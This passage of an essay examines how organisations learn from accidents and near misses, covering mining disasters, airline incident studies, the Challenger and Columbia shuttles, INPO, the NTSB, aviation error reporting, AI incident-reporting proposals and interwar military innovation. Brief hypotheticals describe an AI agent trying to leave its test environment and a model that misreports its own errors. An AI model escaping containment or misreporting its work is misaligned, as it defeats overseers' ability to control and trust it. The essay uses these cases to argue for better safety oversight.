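In August 2009 Madsen suggested that the mining industry might be about to become much safer, because nine people had died at the Crandall Canyon mine in Utah two years earlier. In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 people. According to Safety+Health's *At least 25 dead at mine with history of safety violations*, the mine's operator had received 515 citations and proposed penalties the year before. Aubrey Daniels' *Wanted* reports that the owner's chief executive defended its record by pointing to a low rate of accidents that caused lost working time. One disaster can't refute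 an average, but injury rates were evidently a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. An inquiry panel, quoted by The Pump Handle, found that a small methane ignition had spread because coal dust had built up for miles through the mine.

Airlines provide better evidence on smaller events. Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, examined 1,346 accidents and incidents at 310 American airlines between 1983 and 1997. An incident here is an event that affected or could have affected safety without causing serious injury or substantial damage. Airlines with more past accidents and incidents went on to have slightly lower rates of them.

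The variety of causes mattered more. Haunschild and Sullivan sorted the causes into 23 categories and calculated a score for each airline:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of an airline's causes in category i. An airline whose only cause is pilot error scores 0, and one with four equally common causes scores 1.39. The average airline had about 4 accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures. A one-standard-deviation increase in the variety of causes across an airline's past events was associated with 1.66 fewer such events per 100,000 departures.

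Haunschild and Sullivan think varied causes make it harder for managers to simply blame the pilot. An airline executive told them about two accidents within a year. In one, a pilot took off without de-icing the plane, and in the other, mechanics forgot to replace engine covers. Because the causes looked unrelated, the airline investigated further and traced both to its pressure for on-time departures.

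When Haunschild and Sullivan analysed accidents and incidents separately, the benefit of variety held for both. So airlines can learn from incidents, at least about preventing other incidents. But the study did not test whether incidents also helped to prevent accidents, which is what we would most like to know. Its best-fitting model counted only events from the previous three years and gave the oldest year a third of the weight of the latest. Other time spans gave similar results, so this is only weak evidence that lessons fade quickly.

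*Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler, 2015) argues that companies alternate between learning about safety and forgetting what they learned. According to Avnet's *Never Again*, the study covered 146 drug companies, a third of which had a serious drug error between 1997 and 2004. After an error, companies did more testing and applied for fewer patents, but as time passed they gave safety less priority again. Patents and testing show what companies focused on, not whether their later drugs were safer. Still, a serious error had some of the effects of a slowdown, because it temporarily shifted companies' focus from innovation to safety.

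### Why a near miss can reassure people

Suppose a developer's monitoring software stops an AI agent from leaving its test environment. Staff could conclude that the monitoring works, or worry that the agent tried to leave. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls the first reading a *resilient* near miss and the second a *vulnerable* one, and thinks almost any near miss can be read both ways.

In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure, depending on the version they read. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and differently only after a failure.

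They also tested whether near misses lead people to take more risks. In a version they described with Madsen in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2011, participants operated a rover on Mars. A severe sandstorm was almost certain, and it had a 40 per cent chance of wrecking the rover's wheels. The researchers told half the participants that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. Three-quarters of that group chose to drive on, compared with 13 per cent of the others.

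People can reasonably take some reassurance from safe outcomes when nobody knows the true risk. Suppose experts think a storm has either a 40 per cent or a 5 per cent chance of wrecking the rover, and think the two equally likely. Their average estimate is 22.5 per cent, and after three safe drives it should fall to about 12 per cent. But participants already knew the chance was 40 per cent, so past luck should have made no difference. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that near misses made the risk feel smaller without necessarily changing people's estimate of its probability. Taking comfort from the earlier drives would also be a mistake if a wheel had cracked on one of them, because the crack would be evidence for the higher risk.

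Drawing attention to the harm a near miss could have caused helps, but perhaps not much. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, tested scenarios that included a hurricane and an oil rig facing a dangerous storm. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that hadn't occurred took more risks afterwards. According to an article for AIHA, an American association for workplace health specialists, people who heard about a near miss presented as almost a disaster took about as many precautions as people who had heard of no near miss at all. If that is right, a near miss does harm when nobody explains it, and explaining it well only prevents that harm.

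These were mostly decisions about hypothetical storms, and people may behave differently in real ones. Dillon cites a 1998 study of Hurricane Bertha, which missed South Carolina in 1996 after some residents had evacuated. When Hurricane Fran approached later that summer, the earlier false alarm played only a minor part in their decisions.

### O-rings, foam and the moving baseline

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how a similar tendency developed over years inside NASA. She called it *normalization of deviance*, the process by which an organisation comes to accept repeated departures from its own safety standard as normal.

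The space shuttle's booster rockets were made of segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. By design, the gas should never have damaged the rings, but it eroded one on the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981.

Engineers and managers then followed a sequence that, in Vaughan's account, they repeated for years. They noticed a sign of danger, formally acknowledged the increased risk, reviewed the evidence, formally accepted the risk and launched again. This time, tests suggested that a ring would still seal after considerably more erosion, and there was a second ring behind it, so NASA decided that some erosion was acceptable.

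When erosion returned in February 1984, engineers compared it with what they had already accepted rather than with the original design. In January 1985, on the coldest launch so far, hot gas got past a primary ring, and they found reasons to accept that too. In April a primary ring in another joint burned through, and the gas reached the backup. NASA imposed a *launch constraint*, which was supposed to prevent flights until engineers had dealt with the problem, but a manager waived it for every flight that followed.

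Vaughan thought that people at NASA had followed the proper procedure for each decision, and that each decision departed only slightly from the previous one. She did not think they had broken the rules or knowingly gambled with the crew's lives.

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's boosters, advised against launching *Challenger* the next morning because it would be too cold. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

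That evening the discussion of temperature had concentrated on flights with damaged joints, which showed no clear pattern. When the presidential commission that investigated the accident added the undamaged flights, it found that all four launches with joint temperatures of 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, there would have been about a 1 in 300 chance that all four cold flights were among the seven with damage. NASA could have seen the danger before the accident by also studying the flights without damage.

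The shuttle *Columbia* is a test of whether NASA's lesson from *Challenger* lasted. NASA redesigned the booster joint, and it never failed again. But foam insulation had been falling off the shuttle's fuel tank since the first flight in 1981. NASA's requirements ruled out debris hitting the shuttle, yet repairing the damage became routine maintenance. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports that foam had struck the shuttle on at least seven launches before *Columbia*'s last.

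In October 2002 a piece of foam damaged one of the boosters launching *Atlantis*. Managers asked for a study of the cause, but the deadline slipped until after the next two flights. Vinit Desai, Madsen's co-author on the rocket study, attributes the weak response to NASA counting the flight as a success. The second of those flights was *Columbia*, in January 2003. Foam hit its left wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return to Earth, killing another seven people.

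NASA flew 87 successful missions between the Challenger and Columbia accidents. It kept the specific lesson about the booster joint but not the general one, which was to stop accepting damage the design did not allow. The specific lesson was easier to keep because a redesigned joint works whether or not anyone remembers why it was redesigned. The general lesson depended on managers continuing to ask awkward questions after years without an accident.

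We can't learn from a case study of an accident how often normalization of deviance ends in one. The shuttle had hundreds of parts whose failure could destroy it, and engineers accepted anomalies in many of them that never caused an accident. If NASA had grounded the fleet for every anomaly, the shuttle would hardly have flown. The O-ring erosion should still have stood out, because engineers could see that the rings were not meeting their design standard.

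### Can careful organisations learn enough from small events?

Researchers in the *high-reliability* school think some organisations avoid this. In the 1980s Todd La Porte and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control, that ran dangerous operations with very few serious accidents. The psychologist Karl Weick later described habits such organisations tend to share, such as treating a small error as a possible sign of something larger, distrusting simple explanations and letting whoever knows most about a problem decide, whatever their rank. On a carrier, even a junior sailor who sees a hazard on the flight deck can stop a landing.

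The sociologist Charles Perrow was less hopeful. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after Three Mile Island, he argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and affect one another quickly. Small failures combine in ways that nobody has foreseen, and spread before operators understand them. Extra safety devices can make this worse by adding more parts that interact. On this view, organisations can learn only a limited amount from a near miss, because the next accident will probably involve a different combination of failures.

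In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan compared the two theories using the history of American nuclear weapons. No weapon had ever detonated by accident, which the high-reliability school might have predicted, but he found many near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer drove onto the runway to stop them. Sagan argued that military organisations often failed to learn from such events because units protected their reputations, blamed operators or kept the details secret.

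The argument is hard to settle from safety records. Perrow expects serious accidents to be rare, so a long run without one is only weak evidence against him. If the chance of a disaster is 1 per cent a year, an organisation has about a two-thirds chance of going 40 years without one.

The airline evidence partly supports each side. American Airlines had 24.8 accidents per million departures in 1957–60 and only 3.8 in 1981–86, so a complex and dangerous industry can become much safer, though better aircraft and regulation must explain part of the fall. But Haunschild and Sullivan found that the largest carriers, which flew many types of aircraft, did not benefit from variety in their own accidents and incidents. This fits Sagan's suspicion that complex organisations are worse at learning from their own mistakes. The large carriers seemed to learn from the experience of the industry as a whole,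 and Perrow himself has suggested that airlines are unusually safe partly because information about errors spreads efficiently among them.

### What helps people learn from small events

Organisations probably learn more from a near miss if they have decided beforehand what counts as one. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Lessons Learned from “Lessons Learned”* uses the term for a fault or error that raises the risk of core damage enough for the US nuclear regulator to send an inspection team. The inspectors go because of what could have happened, even if nobody was hurt. NASA, by contrast, judged O-ring damage after each flight, when the crew had already come home safely. An AI developer could decide before a test which actions by an agent would require an investigation, so that staff don't excuse an agent's escape because it happened to be harmless.

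Investigators also need records of uneventful work, as the O-ring temperatures show. The Flight Safety Foundation (2022) argues that airlines should study all their operations, partly because an airline that learns only from accidents and serious incidents has less to learn from as it gets safer. This is probably the best answer to the finding that organisations learn little from success. Rocket engineers may learn little from a successful launch that nobody examines closely, but if someone has recorded the details, people can look for patterns in successes as well as failures.

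Punishment tends to end an inquiry too early. Madsen recommends that investigators focus on finding out exactly what happened. Haunschild and Sullivan found that airlines whose earlier accidents and incidents had more varied causes later had fewer pilot errors. This is consistent with their view that it helps to look for causes beyond the pilot, but they could not rule out that the pilots had simply learned more.

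According to the second BYU article, NASA staff also recorded more near misses, and made better use of them, when leaders emphasised safety and the importance of the project. *Columbia* launched when near-miss reporting was low. This evidence is observational, so leaders and staff may both have been responding to something else, such as a recent accident.

An organisation has to keep what it has learned after the people who learned it leave. Mines with a staff turnover of 37 per cent a year returned to their old level of risk within about five years. An AI laboratory may face a harder problem, because its models change as well as its staff. If a team learns from a near miss that one model misreports its own errors, the lesson will last only if someone turns it into a test that is run on every later model.

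## INPO, the NTSB and aviation reporting, learning bodies that outlast a disaster

Mines and space shuttle managers lost old lessons partly because remembering them was nobody's full-time job. Some American industries have permanent organisations to do that job. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects nuclear plants for the companies that run them. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) collects accounts of errors and close calls from pilots and other aviation staff. All three have operated for more than 45 years, most of that time without a major disaster. If a body set up after one crisis can keep learning in quiet years, the burst view and the steady-learning view may describe two stages of the same process.

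### How INPO works

President Carter appointed the Kemeny Commission to investigate the Three Mile Island accident. Pate, in *Le rôle de l'INPO aux Etats-Unis*, quotes the commission's conclusion that obeying government rules was not enough and that the industry had to set and police its own standards. An industry committee formed after the accident recommended a new institute, according to an account published by the National Academies. The power companies founded INPO in December 1979, nine months after the accident.

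The standard history of INPO is Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). As the title suggests, Rees thinks executives had realised that an accident at the worst-run plant could ruin the whole industry. They also had a direct financial stake, because the Price-Anderson Act makes reactor owners share the cost of a large accident at any plant. Devanney, a critic of the government regulator, argues that this financial stake is what motivated them.

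INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) describes how INPO evaluated nuclear plants. About every two years, a team of 15 to 20 people visited each plant, tested its operators in a simulator and compared its work with standards that often went beyond the law. The team included staff from rival utilities, and member companies lent INPO about a third of its technical staff for 18 to 24 months. These employees then took what they had learned back to their own plants.

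At the end of the visit, INPO privately gave the company's chief executive a rating from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a substantially reduced safety margin). Rees reports that INPO's president also showed the ratings to all the chief executives at a closed meeting, so they all knew whose plants were rated lowest. INPO could take its complaints to a company's board and, as a last resort, suspend its membership. By 2007 it had never suspended a company, but a suspended company would have struggled to get insurance. The operators' collective insurer can read INPO's reports.

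INPO also depends on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government agency that can close a plant. Rees calls the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". In 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years with little effect. In January 1988 INPO's president sent the owner's directors a scathing letter about the company's management, and the two top executives soon left. According to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), INPO has twice shown its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

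Much of INPO's later work began with statistics. Main generator failures doubled between 1999 and 2003, and the shutdowns they caused rose from about two a year to about five. In 2004, without an accident to prompt it, INPO began sending specialist teams to inspect generators. By 2007 INPO reported only that the trend had stabilised and might be improving.

### Whether INPO made plants safer

American plants improved enormously after 1979. These are INPO's own figures:

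| Measure | Early 1980s | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of maximum output a typical plant produced | 63 per cent | Above 91 per cent |
| Automatic emergency shutdowns per plant per year | 6 | None at most plants |
| Workers' collective radiation dose, and industrial accident rate | High | About a seventh of the 1980s level |

It is much harder to say how much of this INPO caused. Every operator joined, so there are no non-members for comparison. Over the same period, the NRC tightened its rules and inspections, operators gained experience, and owners closed some troubled plants, which raised the average. Davis and Wolfram's *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012) also attributes a 10 per cent improvement in operating performance to electricity deregulation and the mergers of plant owners that came with it. INPO's Jeff Place, interviewed in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff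 Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), gives the utilities most of the credit and names several other bodies that contributed.

Supporters also point out that the US has not had another meltdown, but this is weaker evidence of improvement than the fall in emergency shutdowns, which used to be common enough for a trend to show. American power reactors had run for roughly 450 reactor-years by March 1979 and have run for about ten times as many since. Even if the risk had never changed, a single meltdown would have had about a one in eleven chance of falling in the first eleventh of that record.

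INPO can also miss things. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught it. INPO then sent every plant recommendations based on the case, and its inspectors checked how each plant responded.

Foreign operators copied the model after Chernobyl. According to The Option Space, a newsletter on AI governance, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) adopted INPO's peer evaluations and performance data sharing. WANO is not backed by an international regulator that can close a plant. The owner of Fukushima Daiichi was a member, and WANO broadened its reviews and made them more frequent only after the 2011 accident.

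### The NTSB

Congress created the NTSB while combining federal transport agencies into a new Department of Transportation, not in response to a crash, and the NTSB opened in April 1967. An earlier version did follow a disaster. After a senator died in a 1935 airliner crash, Congress criticised the government's handling of air safety, and in 1938 it set up an independent Air Safety Board. President Roosevelt abolished that board in a reorganisation two years later. So a learning body can begin without a crisis, at least when the government is already rearranging the agencies concerned, and a reorganisation can also end one.

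The NTSB investigates accidents but can't write rules or fine anyone. In aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does both. The separation matters because the FAA's own rules or controllers may have contributed to a crash. The NTSB lets the airline, the manufacturer and the unions help establish the facts, but it bars their lawyers and insurers and determines the probable cause itself. Courts can't admit its final reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to hide what they know.

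The NTSB's recommendations have no legal force, though the Department of Transportation has to reply to those it receives within 90 days. The NTSB says that recipients have adopted more than 80 per cent of its recommendations. That is impressive, but the NTSB itself decides which responses are acceptable, and some recipients would have made the change anyway. The figure also doesn't measure how quickly recipients acted. In 1970 the NTSB asked for automatic systems to stop trains before they collide. Congress required them in 2008, after a collision in Los Angeles killed 25 people, and railways finished installing them in 2020, half a century after the NTSB's request. This is a good example of Congress acting after a crisis on work done quietly long before it.

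A delay in fixing aircraft doors did much more harm. In June 1972 the cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 blew out in flight. The pilots landed with everyone alive, and the NTSB recommended changes to the door and the cabin floor, but it couldn't require them. The FAA left the manufacturer to arrange the door repairs voluntarily. In March 1974 the same kind of door blew out on a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, killing 346 people. Congress separated the NTSB completely from the Department of Transportation the following year, though it was also responding to complaints of political interference in the agency's staffing.

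### Reporting one's own mistakes

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport near Washington when its crew took a controller's clearance to mean they could descend immediately. The aircraft hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the TWA crew.

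The FAA set up a programme for reporting such errors in 1975. It soon realised that pilots wouldn't confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so it asked NASA, which has no power over pilots, to run the system. The ASRS opened in April 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can all report. NASA's analysts remove the names and return the identifying part of the form to the reporter as proof of filing.

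The FAA may still record a violation that it later discovers on its own, but it waives the fine or suspension for anyone who reported the violation within ten days. The waiver doesn't apply to deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or to people whom the FAA has found in violation within the previous five years. It is therefore limited to honest mistakes that did no great damage, the events the authorities would otherwise be least likely to hear about.

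The ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early years and now receives roughly 100,000 a year, about twenty times as many. The number grew because more people know about the system and trust it, not because flying became twenty times as dangerous, so it is a poor measure of risk. The reports are useful for their detail, such as how the wording of a clearance misled a crew. Haunschild and Sullivan found that large airlines learned mainly from industry-wide experience, which suggests that sharing reports across the industry is valuable, though their study did not test the ASRS.

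Collecting many reports does not guarantee that anyone will act on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter collided with an airliner near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB found that between October 2021 and December 2024, helicopters and airliners near the airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically 15,214 times. In 85 of these cases, about two a month, they came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The FAA had access to this information but kept the helicopter route open.

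### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry also reacted to a disaster by promising to regulate itself. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association launched Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. The programme had more than 100 management practices but set no limits on emissions. Companies assessed their own progress. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

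King and Lenox tested whether it worked, using the toxic emissions that 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, reported to the government between 1987 and 1996. They gave more weight to chemicals that companies had to report in smaller spills, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they predicted each plant's emissions from its size and type of product, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

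Members started out dirtier than comparable non-members and improved more slowly. When King and Lenox adjusted for fixed differences between firms, the gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant, so the safest conclusion is that the programme did not speed up its members' improvement. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half. From 1990 non-members improved faster than before, while members continued at about their old rate. One explanation is that joining protected a company from public pressure, which then fell on non-members.

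The finding has limits. Members may have reported their early emissions more fully, which would make them look dirtier. Emissions are also an odd test of a programme created in response to an accident, and later researchers found fewer accidents at members' plants. The industry eventually made some of the changes its critics wanted. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), it replaced the original codes and added a compulsory security programme that outsiders verify.

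### When self-policing works

King and Lenox thought INPO had succeeded, where Responsible Care had not, because it involved fewer companies, less competition and a regulator that could punish shirkers. The table applies these conditions, along with shared fate, to the developers of the most advanced AI:

| | Nuclear operators | Chemical firms | Leading AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 27 INPO members in 2007 | About 1,500, with 130 to 160 in the programme | Perhaps a dozen |
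| Competition | Low when INPO began, as most were regional monopolies | High | Very high |
| Shared fate | Strong | Moderate, mostly through reputation | Uncertain |
| Outside pressure | A regulator that can close plants, and insurers | No outside verification at first | No US agency that licenses models |

There are about as many AI developers as nuclear operators, but the two groups have little else in common. A nuclear accident hurts every operator, but customers who lose faith in one AI company may switch to another. Safety also paid for itself at nuclear plants. Place told Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, or about $60 million a year per plant at the old rate of six shutdowns a year. An AI company that delays a model to investigate a strange result may just lose sales.

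The oil industry had INPO as a model but did not fully follow it. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout killed 11 workers in 2010, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill called for the industry to transform its safety culture, alongside stronger government oversight. It recommended a body like INPO, and World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* quotes its argument that the whole industry's reputation depends on its worst performers. INPO doesn't lobby for nuclear power, and the commission warned that the American Petroleum Institute, a lobby group, was the wrong organisation to run the oil industry's equivalent. In 2011 the industry put its new Center for Offshore Safety within the institute anyway.

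INPO may now be losing some of its advantages. Camacho reports that only one of the nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors has joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers, though others say they may join. The NRC plans fewer inspections, and its chairman has justified this by the industry's strong safety culture. Performance is good, with 90 of 95 reactors in the top category according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. But if Rees is right that companies listen to INPO partly because the NRC stands behind it, good results under both are weak grounds for cutting the NRC's inspections. INPO has also reduced its own effort. According to the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, INPO's visits between WANO reviews now start with a team of four, and it adds people where a plant's performance calls for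 it. INPO's continuous monitoring of plants' data may compensate for this.

### What proposals for AI borrow

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) compared reporting systems in nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation and medicine. They found that one system rarely serves both learning and accountability well, because people stop reporting voluntarily if they expect a fine. They suggest a separate system for each purpose, and separate channels for people who see different kinds of incident. The FAA, for example, has eight voluntary programmes for different groups of staff.

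Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a stricter system in which a developer would have to write a structured argument that an advanced model does not threaten national security before releasing it. Any event that weakens a claim in that argument would be an incident, so a near miss would count. For example, if the developer had claimed that a model couldn't help an amateur find software vulnerabilities, and an amateur then used it to find one, the developer would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours, even if nobody had exploited the flaw. This avoids having to decide after a harmless outcome whether the event mattered.

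The agency could then investigate the cause and require every relevant developer to improve its safeguards. Ortega takes the investigation from the NTSB and the rule-making from the FAA, but gives both to one agency. That might have prevented the Paris crash, since the recommendation would have been an order. It also gives up the separation that lets the NTSB criticise the FAA, and developers may be less frank with an investigator who can impose costs on them. The proposal covers only models already released to the public, so it would miss an agent that escaped from a test inside a laboratory. (Proposals to place outside evaluators inside AI companies would cover that gap and are closer to INPO's inspections.)

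Some governments now require AI incident reports. According to Wei and Heim, only China and the European Union had adopted such mandates for general-purpose AI by July 2025. A California law passed that September requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour limit. Because both laws carry penalties, they are better suited to holding developers accountable than to encouraging candid learning.

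No one can yet tell from the existing public databases whether AI is becoming more dangerous. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, point out that more reports could mean riskier systems, more use or more press attention. If incidents double while use triples, the risk per use has fallen by a third. Self-driving cars are the exception, because California makes companies that test them report both collisions and miles driven. For other kinds of AI, Abraham, Chen and colleagues recommend that expert panels judge whether a type of harm is rare, spreading or under control, as public health agencies do when data on a disease are incomplete.

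An AI equivalent of the ASRS would need to offer a different kind of protection. Pilots report partly because the FAA, which can suspend their licences, promises not to if they report. AI engineers have no licence to lose and are more likely to fear dismissal, or a lawsuit for revealing trade secrets. Protection from their employers would therefore matter more to them than immunity from a regulator.

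## Military innovation in peacetime

Nuclear inspectors and accident investigators can learn in a quiet year because plants keep running and aircraft keep flying. An army at peace has few ways to find out whether its plans would work. *Two Lectures* (Murray, 2002) cites the historian Michael Howard's comparison of an army between wars to a surgeon who must spend twenty or thirty years reading books and practising on rubber dummies before operating on live patients again.

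Peacetime armies are a demanding test of whether institutions can adapt without a crisis. They have years to prepare, full-time staff, their own schools and usually a rival to plan against. They also have a budget, though most governments kept it small in the 1920s and 1930s until war was close. If organisations learn mainly from their own serious failures, as the statistical studies of mines and rocket launches suggest, we would expect armies to waste most of their peacetime years.

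### Two accounts of why armies change

In *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), the political scientist Barry Posen studied France, Britain and Germany between the world wars. He argued that officers usually resist major change because it upsets routines and careers, and because nobody can prove in peacetime that it will work. Armed forces change mainly after a defeat, or when a growing foreign threat leads civilian leaders to intervene. These leaders know little about tactics, so they also need help from an officer who already wants the change.

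Stephen Rosen disagreed in *Winning the Next War* (1991), which relies mostly on American cases from 1905 to 1960. In his account, peacetime change begins when respected senior officers develop a new *theory of victory*, an explanation of what the next war will look like and how to win it. They turn the theory into tasks that officers can practise, then create a promotion path that lets specialists in those tasks reach high rank without giving up their speciality. Change can go only as fast as these specialists rise through the ranks, which takes about a generation.

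The lecture notes for MIT OpenCourseWare's *Military Innovation* (2005) pair Posen's theory with British air defence and Rosen's with American aircraft carriers. Each theory may be right about its own best case, but the carrier case supports Posen's theory more than this pairing suggests.

### Aircraft carriers

After the First World War, Admiral William Sims returned to run the US Naval War College, where officers played war games with miniature fleets. The instructors let players use aircraft as they liked, as long as the planes did only what real pilots said they could do. In a game at the end of 1923, before the US Navy had an operational carrier, one side launched 200 aircraft and damaged all the enemy's carriers and a battleship.

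The games showed how carriers differ from battleships. A battleship fires continuously and can switch targets during a battle. A carrier's planes arrive together, then have to fly back, refuel and rearm, so its power depends on how many it can send at once. Suppose every 12 attacking planes disable one carrier, and the enemy has four carriers. A strike of 12 planes leaves three carriers able to hit back, but a strike of 48 leaves none.

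Captain Joseph Reeves supervised the war games of 1924–25 and then went to sea with the *Langley*, the navy's first carrier. He and his crew parked planes on the deck, improved the cables that stopped them on landing, and sped up refuelling. Within a year the ship could operate 48 aircraft instead of 14. Murray says two later American carriers each carried over five times as many aircraft as British ones, though this is probably true only of the smallest British carriers.

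The promotion path came from outside the navy, after a disaster. In September 1925 the navy's airship *Shenandoah* broke up in a storm, killing 14 people, and the army airman Billy Mitchell publicly accused military leaders of negligence. President Coolidge appointed a board to review aviation policy. Admiral William Moffett, the head of the navy's aviation bureau, was well connected with leading politicians, and the board recommended that only aviators should command carriers. Congress wrote this rule into law in 1926. Rosen's promotion path therefore existed partly because a crisis had created an opportunity for reform and Moffett was ready to use it.

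The rule also produced results in less than a generation, because several senior officers went to flight school to meet it. One of them, William Halsey, qualified as a naval aviator at 52 and later commanded carriers against Japan.

The navy tested these ideas in regular fleet exercises. War college instructors often served as umpires and used the results in the next year's games. In 1929 the carrier *Saratoga* left the main fleet and made a successful mock attack on the Panama Canal. Umpires judged the carrier sunk later the same day, so both supporters and doubters of carriers could cite the exercise.

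Most naval opinion still treated the battleship as the main weapon in 1941. That December, the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor sank or damaged all eight battleships there, while the American carriers were at sea. Six months later, carrier aircraft won the Battle of Midway. The US Navy had built carriers and trained people to operate them in peacetime, but it put them at the centre of the fleet only after a disaster, much as the preparation view would predict. Preparation did not give the US a clear lead, because Japan had developed carriers too. Matthew Tattar of the US Naval War College makes a similar argument, reported in The Signal (2025), that rivals copy and counter new technology so quickly that being first matters less than people assume.

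### Tanks in Germany and Britain

Germany had lost the First World War, so on Posen's account it had the strongest reason to change. The Treaty of Versailles limited its army to 100,000 men and banned tanks. General Hans von Seeckt set up 57 committees to study the war and asked them which situations had surprised the army, how well its prewar ideas had worked, how to use the new weapons, and which problems remained unsolved. By 1922 the army was practising with motor vehicles in the Harz mountains, and later it used cars covered in plywood as mock tanks. In 1932 two senior generals rewrote its main combat manual.

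The German army kept its methods of 1918 and added tanks to them. It trained tank crews to fight alongside infantry, artillery and engineers. It also dropped ideas that failed in practice. According to Kuo's *The Promise and Surprising Peril of Military Innovation* (2021), it considered using guerrillas to delay an invasion but gave up the plan after guerrilla warfare failed in exercises between 1927 and 1929.

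Change still met resistance. *Interwar Airpower, Grand Strategy, and Military Innovation*, an article in The Strategy Bridge, describes how Heinz Guderian, the best-known German advocate of tanks, took ideas from British writers and faced opposition within his own army. One future field marshal told him that an exercise was "all nonsense". In 1940, tank divisions made up less than a tenth of the army but led the defeat of France.

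The Germans studied the war so hard because they had lost it. The British, who had won, did not set up a comparable committee until 1932. But the German army examined its tactics much more honestly than its strategy, and Murray thinks it repeated nearly all of its strategic mistakes in the next war. It prepared for a war in central Europe and then had to fight from North Africa to the Arctic without adequate supplies or intelligence.

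After the First World War, the British army had to police an empire larger than ever with fewer soldiers and less money than before 1914, according to Kuo. From 1919 to 1932, the government told the armed forces to budget on the assumption that there would be no major war for ten years. The tank theorists J. F. C. Fuller and Basil Liddell Hart offered a solution, arguing that a small force made up almost entirely of tanks could win battles at less cost than infantry and artillery.

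Britain tested mechanised forces before any other country had a comparable brigade, but the results were poor:

- **1927:** The experimental force had to capture some high ground. The opposing infantry marched overnight and got there first.
- **1928:** The same infantry division, now with some tanks and armoured cars of its own, fought the force to a stalemate. The officer in charge had designed the exercises to expose its weaknesses.
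- **1934:** A tank brigade with mechanised infantry and artillery tried to raid behind enemy lines. Its opponents blocked its retreat with mines and anti-tank guns.

Liddell Hart concluded from the early trials that the force needed fewer non-tank vehicles. The trials gave him some grounds for this, since the force mixed tanks with unarmoured vehicles and lacked suitable equipment, but he had also believed it beforehand. After 1934 the Royal Tank Corps blamed the commander, and his plan for a mixed division lost support. The last prewar design for an armoured division had one infantry battalion, though four later became standard.

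In North Africa from early 1941 to mid-1942, British tanks repeatedly attacked German anti-tank guns with little help from infantry or artillery, and suffered heavy losses. British results improved from July 1942, when commanders went back to using all three together. Kuo thinks the peacetime innovation had made the army worse. That is plausible, but by then the Germans' supply lines had lengthened and the British were receiving better tanks from the US, which could also explain the improvement.

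Historians used to say that conservative generals had suppressed the tank enthusiasts. Murray still gives this some weight, citing the army's disdain for intellectual officers, but adds that Fuller was hard to get on with. Kuo argues that the enthusiasts largely got their way. Either way, the British army had time and ran trials, but didn't learn what it needed to from them.

### What each force had before it fought

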